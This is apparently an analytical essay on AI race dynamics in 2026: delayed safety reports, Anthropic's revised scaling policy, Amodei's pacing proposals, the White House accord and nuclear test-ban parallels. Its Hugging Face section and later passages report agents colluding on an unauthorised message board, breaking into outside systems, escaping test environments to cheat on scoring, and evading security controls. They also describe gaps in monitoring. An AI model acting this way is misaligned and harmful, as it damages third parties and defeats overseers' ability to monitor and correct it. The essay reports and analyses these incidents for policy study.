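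Precise figures are scarcer for 2026 models, and the best dates are for OpenAI's Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had them. Evaluation of those abilities therefore lasted at least 25 days, much longer than some testers had with o3. But Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, so it is a poor guide to how long the company tests an ordinary update.

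Test results can also become outdated even when nobody shortens the test. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people with dangerous biology. It found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so the results are for a model that is no longer the best.

### Safety reports published late

Companies usually publish a report on their tests, called a *system card* or *model card*, when they release a model. But OpenAI published the one for GPT-4o almost three months after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later.

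OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. The next day it promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". The promise therefore depends heavily on which models OpenAI counts as frontier. OpenAI cited past reports as examples, including one on its deep research tool that came out about three weeks after the tool's launch.

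A late report keeps outsiders from looking for mistakes until many people are already using the model, but it does not prove that the tests were late or poor. These cases are weak evidence of a smaller safety margin and almost no evidence of its cause, since a company could delay a report through haste, secrecy or lack of staff. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so some of the delays of 2024 and 2025 would now be illegal there.

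### When a rival's release changes the rules

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it appeared.

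The clause makes most sense for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second company's strict safeguards may achieve little once that model is available. The clause makes much less sense for accidents, because each company's system can go wrong by itself, and neglecting it is no safer when a rival is careless too. If three companies each run an independent 5% risk of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one loses control is about 14%.

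OpenAI gives a competitive reason for the clause that does not depend on praise of speed. A clause like this reduces a safety margin only once a company uses it, and OpenAI did not invoke it in its August 2026 account of how it was handling Astra.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy linked each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy more dangerous models until those safeguards were ready. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. It now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

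Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. But it adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was acting on a forecast of what its rivals would do.

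An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
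| Strong evidence that all those with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| None of the above | No promise to delay |

The top row closely resembles Armstrong's model, in which a leader can be more cautious as its lead grows. The second row resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms stop only if they trust one another enough. Anthropic seems to have reached much the same conclusions as the theorists. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix.

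But the leader in Armstrong's model knows how far ahead it is, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has "clear evidence" about rivals who keep their best work secret. Anyone who wants to delay must therefore prove the case for it, as Thiokol's engineers had to before the Challenger launch. American companies also overtake each other so often that the bottom row of the table probably describes the usual situation.

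The February change was smaller than headlines suggested. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version extended it to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections, though it weakened future ones, including a commitment to security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models.

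Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but became more positive. They think a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken was worth less than an honest account of its limits. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They worry most that a company that drops the promise is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

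Anthropic gave reasons besides competition. It said that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards alone. It also blamed politics, writing that policy had shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" while federal action on safety had stalled.

Of the companies' explanations, this one comes closest to showing an effect of speed rhetoric. Politicians who talked about winning may have helped keep federal safety rules from passing, and Anthropic then cited the lack of such rules when it weakened its own. But the link is indirect, and Congress has been slow to regulate technology companies for decades, including when nobody was talking about an AI race.

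### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in closed environments, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026). About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. The agents also got into other companies' systems, including a customer's environment at the computing firm Modal Labs.

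On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They may have wanted to avoid delay, but they may also have honestly misjudged what the alert meant.

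CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in. If staff saw it during those months and grew used to it, the case would resemble what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which NASA's engineers came to accept burnt O-rings. If they noticed it only in June, they made one bad decision under uncertainty.

In August OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the wider monitoring the company then introduced uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitors everything at that rate gets about a sixth less work done. OpenAI also wrote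 that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These figures show that OpenAI worked faster without the extra safeguards, but not that anyone left them out for that reason. Managers may have underestimated what the agents could do, as the designers of Castle Bravo underestimated their bomb.

Other facts are hard to explain by haste alone. The break-in happened during a test, so a longer testing period before release would not have prevented it, and might have given the agents more time. OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much about alignment as about security. Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. One company's unusual hurry is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though industry-wide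 pressure could still be part of it.

The outside investigation was too narrow to settle whether managers had felt pressure to keep the tests running. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI. They studied what the agents did and why, much as Penney's committee at Windscale studied what happened in the reactor. Their report covers 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune (2026) says that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the last week of that period. Both periods start long after the behaviour first emerged.

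California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The allegation is not proof, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages from the time, which would be better evidence about haste than anything the company has published since.

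A later review suggests that the monitoring gap was wider than OpenAI had implied. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, METR said that when the researchers began their work, OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August statement that its earlier monitoring had focused partly on frontier runs of this kind. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

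### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it said it would publish a risk report every three to six months to explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the danger. On 20 October METR published a review of one of these reports, examining Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low.

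METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

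A safety margin that depends on models' limited capability shrinks as the models improve, so a company could keep every test and monitor and still end up less safe after a year of rapid progress. METR's review does not show that competition weakened Anthropic's monitoring, though, and it is not evidence about rhetoric.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders see material that made it look worse. Its policy requires outside review only for highly capable models whose reports it has heavily redacted, and Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require it. The policy also lets reviewers publish their disagreements, which makes the reports more useful than ordinary publicity. But a critical review cannot stop a release, whereas a promise to pause might have.

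### Work that the companies did stop

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until they met stricter security rules, and the company moved safety research to the new systems first.

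OpenAI slowed development on its own, at least briefly, which is good evidence that a company can slow down during a race. Six months earlier, in February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could do this without help from regulators, Semafor reported. OpenAI's written rules helped, because they required it to have safeguards in place before further developing a model with critical abilities.

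However, the pause lasted only two weeks and followed a public embarrassment. NASA found it easier to stop for 21 months after the fire killed three astronauts than to postpone a test beforehand. A costly pause after a private warning, such as the alert of 27 June, would be a better sign of restraint.

OpenAI's capacity to assess such risks is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The report is not firm evidence that a safeguard has been lost until someone outside the company can say how many people do this work and whether they can delay a release.

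Anthropic had shown restraint earlier. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become very popular. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. As the race models predict, Anthropic held back while it was ahead, until a rival caught up. The release was not necessarily reckless, since by then Claude would have added less to what the public could already do.

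### Accidents that happen to somebody else

Competition can also make companies more careful about faults that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes *product accidents*, which harm customers, from *non-product accidents*, which harm third parties. The market punishes product accidents much more reliably.

Even for product accidents, the effect of competition depends on whether customers can judge safety. Trout's review of economic models finds that companies selling close substitutes may compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it, but that companies tend to spend too little when buyers cannot judge safety. More competitors can also mean less safety research, because each company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

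Hugging Face was a third party, and the agents were taking a test, not serving a customer. Trout's example of a catastrophic non-product accident, published the year before, was an AI model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The July incident was less severe, but market pressure does least to prevent accidents of this kind. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill. His distinction between product and non-product accidents still holds without the insurance argument, because someone who has never bought from OpenAI cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

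OpenAI did lose weeks of research and was sued over the incident, so third-party accidents do have consequences for the company. But those consequences came afterwards, from publicity and the courts.

### A race to the top

Anthropic's leaders argue that competition can improve safety even where customers do not see it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it works partly through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

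The best evidence for the idea is that other companies copied Anthropic's policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the 11 companies that Williams and Freund count as having followed Anthropic, adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since made such frameworks mandatory. Some developers also adopted filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. In terms of the extended Armstrong model, skilled staff who prefer careful employers help a company regain some of the ground it loses through safety work. Their preference could also help with rare catastrophes, because engineers can judge a company's precautions better than customers can.

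Companies can copy weaker rules as easily as stronger ones. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI published its clause about rivals six months later. OpenAI may have reached the idea independently, but a race to the top would produce the opposite pattern. The account of hiring also comes from Amodei, who has an interest in believing it.

Amodei's critics mainly object that Anthropic has to build leading models to have this influence, and so speeds up the race it warns about. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because it warns against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build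 unsafe AI. But in the same essay, which asks for slower development, he uses the argument from rivalry himself, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The disagreement depends on how careful Anthropic is and how its rivals would behave without it. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are equally likely to build a decisive AI first, and that Anthropic would run a 5% risk of catastrophe and each rival 20%. The overall risk is 15%. If Anthropic drops out and its rivals don't change, the risk rises to 20%, so Anthropic's presence helps. But if the rivals would run only a 12% risk with one fewer competitor, Anthropic's presence raises the overall risk from 12% to 15%.

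The case for staying in the race also weakens if the careful company is less careful than it believes. If its real risk is 15%, the overall risk with all three companies is 18.3%, and the other two would only have to become slightly safer without it for its departure to lower that risk. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report are therefore relevant to whether Anthropic should be racing.

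## Whether calls to slow down change a race

Amodei has asked everyone in the race to slow down together, while his critics want Anthropic to leave it. He calls his proposal *pacing*, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without a full halt. If praise of speed can make people hurry, calls for restraint might slow them down. After earlier calls for restraint, the nuclear powers stopped testing bombs for almost three years from late 1958, but AI companies carried on when thousands of people asked them to pause in 2023.

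### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1954 fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The next month Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear testing. Scientists later found that milk contained radioactive strontium from fallout, and in January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

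Governments stopped testing only when it also suited them. The Soviet Union announced a halt on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests and just before the United States began one. That summer, experts from East and West concluded in Geneva that about 170 land stations and some ships could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, if the Soviet Union did the same.

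The approaching date made both sides hurry. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before it, and the Soviet Union resumed testing and did not stop until 3 November. The nuclear powers set off 116 explosions in 1958, about twice as many as the year before.

Then the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing. Nobody built the monitoring network, so each side relied on its own seismographs and air samples. In January 1959 American scientists reported that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Others calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which Soviet leaders regarded as spying. It was also unclear what counted as a "test", because scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments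 that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, to check that weapons would not go off by accident.

Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests that must have taken months to prepare. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, still the record for one year.

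Public fear of fallout helped bring about a halt in nuclear testing that held for 34 months without a treaty or inspectors. But the halt did not slow the arms race as a whole. No country had limited production, and the American stockpile grew from about 7,000 warheads in 1958 to more than 22,000 in 1961. The lasting result was the treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the air, under water and in space. States could detect such tests from outside the testing country, so they did not need inspectors. Testing moved underground, and most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history came after the treaty.

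### The letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the first of more than 30,000 people to sign.

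No leading company announced a pause. Musk registered a new AI company that same month and launched it as xAI in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He did not present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail.

No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, but this was probably not because of the letter, since OpenAI's competitors were still trying to match GPT-4. The letter was also about training, which outsiders could not see, so the lack of releases doesn't show that companies paused it. The letter may have helped put AI safety on the agenda for Biden's order and the British summit that autumn, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 alone had alarmed politicians.

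Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He has a point about laboratory work, but governments could have used the time to work out how to monitor training or verify an agreement, and by 2026 they still had no good way to do either.

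### What AI company staff asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

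The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a public list of names could raise trust between firms a little, even if no signatory promises anything. But signing requires little, and some of these people already had the authority to slow their own company's work.

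### Three steps and a quick rejection

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which convinced him that a similar group of more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

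He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its promises.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

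Anthropic committed only to the first step, and it has since begun working with evaluators. That step slows a company least, but the other two depend on it because nobody can trust a limit without a way to check it.

Altman and Musk responded favourably. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft did too, all within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the race slowed.

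Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he told journalists in Ireland that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. He later wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

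This is the most direct use of the race frame, because two of the people best placed to pass or block a law were using it against a safety proposal. But they were partly arguing against something Amodei had not proposed. Johnson opposed a moratorium, while Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Johnson also said that companies should take the lead on safety, one day after the head of a leading company had explained that the company could not do the most useful things without the government.

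The slogan probably did not stop a law. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and significant safety legislation as unlikely before a major incident. Trump's allies also argued that the warnings were overblown or self-serving, an argument that would apply even if China had no AI companies.

### The hotline and the accord

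Later in September Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on a state visit, and the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps in a footnote to his second essay. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either builds. It also helps only if the people who see an incident recognise it as one, and OpenAI's on-call staff did not when an alert reached them in June.

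On 29 September the heads of the leading American companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary and refers only vaguely to future laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

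Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Both descriptions are accurate. Sixteen days after dismissing calls for a slowdown, Trump had persuaded six companies to accept outside checks, but the accord did not call for them to slow down. The same day, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent. While Altman was speaking at the launch, *The New York Times* reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed those concerns.

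### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
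- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain thresholds of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic also delayed *pretraining* its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better *classifiers*, the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others.

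The delay to pretraining matters more for the race than the pause in releases. A model withheld from customers can still speed up work on the next one if Anthropic's own researchers can use it. Similarly, the nuclear powers stopped testing bombs but kept producing them.

Because American companies are so closely matched, a six-week delay puts Anthropic at real risk of falling behind, but investors did not seem to mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the effects of a delay, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but it does count against the idea that share prices always fall when a company is cautious.

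Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, but after one of its models had got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's delay is more impressive because it didn't follow an incident. It is still weak evidence that calls to slow down work, because Amodei ran the company that slowed down and had to persuade only his own colleagues and investors.

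Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but argued that developers should keep building smarter AI. In the Futurism article *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it. Altman could fairly answer that if OpenAI slowed down alone, it would mostly hand the lead to another developer. Amodei delayed his next model even though he could have made the same argument.

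### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's most original principle is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable, although safety and security staff can use it immediately. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Suppose that a new model takes 180 days to build, and that each model helps to build its successor in half the time the last one took. The tenth model would then take about eight hours. A fixed wait puts a floor under these times:

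| Wait after each model | Time to build ten models | Most models possible in a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 486 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 900 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 1,170 days | 4 |

The halving is hypothetical, but it shows why a short wait can have a real effect. The wait adds little delay while models take months to build, but it would become the main limit on speed if they took days. The table overstates the effect because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. A company could also train a string of models that are each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them advances the frontier.

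Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors. A less damning explanation is that a law would make every company wait, while a self-imposed wait puts only Anthropic at a disadvantage. Gan's model predicts this disadvantage, because rivals respond only partially when one firm slows down alone.

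### What is binding

Most of what happened between July and early December was a request or a promise:

| Step | Who would have to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | US government | Request |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Its own promise, which it has begun to keep |
| Incident hotline | United States and China | Arrangement to share warnings |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary |
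| Delayed training, 14-day wait, paused releases | Anthropic | Its own decisions, which it can reverse |
| Limits on superintelligence | AI companies | OpenAI's proposal |
| Five principles | Congress | Amodei's proposal |

Nothing in the table gives a court or a regulator the power to make a company slow down. The strongest official restraint of the year still came in June, when the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. The officials responsible believed in the race, and they did more to hold back those models than any call for restraint has done since.

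### Whether progress has slowed

The companies kept releasing models after September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch AI's index, the highest score until November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and it set a record of 174. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, that month, and Google's Gemini 4 was available by early December. Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had supported pacing in September, attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement.

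The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, but this one took about two. Two readings so close together can't establish a trend, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

The November models are also a poor test of the September essay. A company needs months to train and check a model, so much of the work on them was probably under way before Amodei wrote it. His delay could affect only models that Anthropic begins to train in January or later. If progress continued at the old rate from 169, the best score would reach about 183 by September 2027. A score well above that would suggest that no company had slowed down. A lower score would be harder to interpret, since a shortage of chips could also cause it.

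A more basic problem with the comparison with the old rate is that, if AI is now speeding up AI research, companies could be going slower than they otherwise would and still faster than last year. Amodei wrote in September that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing. That may well be true, but then the index alone can't show whether he has kept his word. Evaluators inside the companies would be better able to tell, because they can see which experiments staff postponed and why.

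### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting him decide the pace. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader most. Karpf thinks the industry should not regulate itself at all.

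This objection is strong against voluntary pacing but much weaker against the law Amodei proposed in November, which would let outsiders block Anthropic's own training. He also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, neither of which would obviously help a company protect its lead. Mowshowitz (2026) supports him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

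A self-interested offer can still be worthwhile. The Soviet Union proposed a nuclear test ban just after finishing its own tests, when a ban plainly suited it, yet the proposal led to almost three years without American, British or Soviet tests. A government should care less about whether the proposer is sincere than about whether the limit applies equally to everyone and whether someone independent can check it.

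Safety campaigners complain of almost the opposite, that Anthropic is still going too fast. On 19 November, the day after the statement that called it unsafe, Anthropic's shares began trading and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz likewise argues that even the best practices Anthropic encourages others to copy are "woefully inadequate", so its example does not make up for how much it speeds up the race.

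Amodei announced the delay 12 days after the statement. Public pressure may have influenced him, but he had been arguing for a slower pace since September, and moving more than 100 staff probably takes longer than 12 days to plan. Whatever prompted the delay, the campaigners' broader point is that a company that believes the danger is as great as Amodei describes has given up only six weeks, and reserves the right to start again in January if it is satisfied with its own progress.

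### China, inspection and antitrust law

Amodei wants an agreement with China and continued controls on the chips it can buy. He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Chinese critics can fairly call this containment, since China would be agreeing to a slower race in which it stays behind. Amodei answers that the controls make it easier for American companies to slow down, but that gives Beijing no reason to agree.

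A narrower agreement to share warnings would be easier to reach than limits on progress. Neither government gains when an AI system escapes its developers' control, so both have a reason to warn each other when one does, as the hotline allows. Limits on progress would require the side that is behind to give up its chance to catch up.

Checking such limits would also be harder than checking the test ban of 1963. A nuclear explosion in the air leaves fallout that other countries can collect. Inspectors might notice a very large training run from its demand for chips and electricity, but a 14-day wait leaves no trace outside the company, so they would have to see what its researchers were using the model for. American companies might accept evaluators from an organisation such as METR, much as banks admit supervisors. China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that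 access, for the same reason that stopped inspections in 1959.

In the United States, the main obstacle to AI companies slowing down together is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that privately agreed to postpone a generation of models would be relying on a very similar argument.

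A company can still slow down by itself and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did in November. Congress could also require a waiting period or exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law. Control of Congress changes in January, but any such bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
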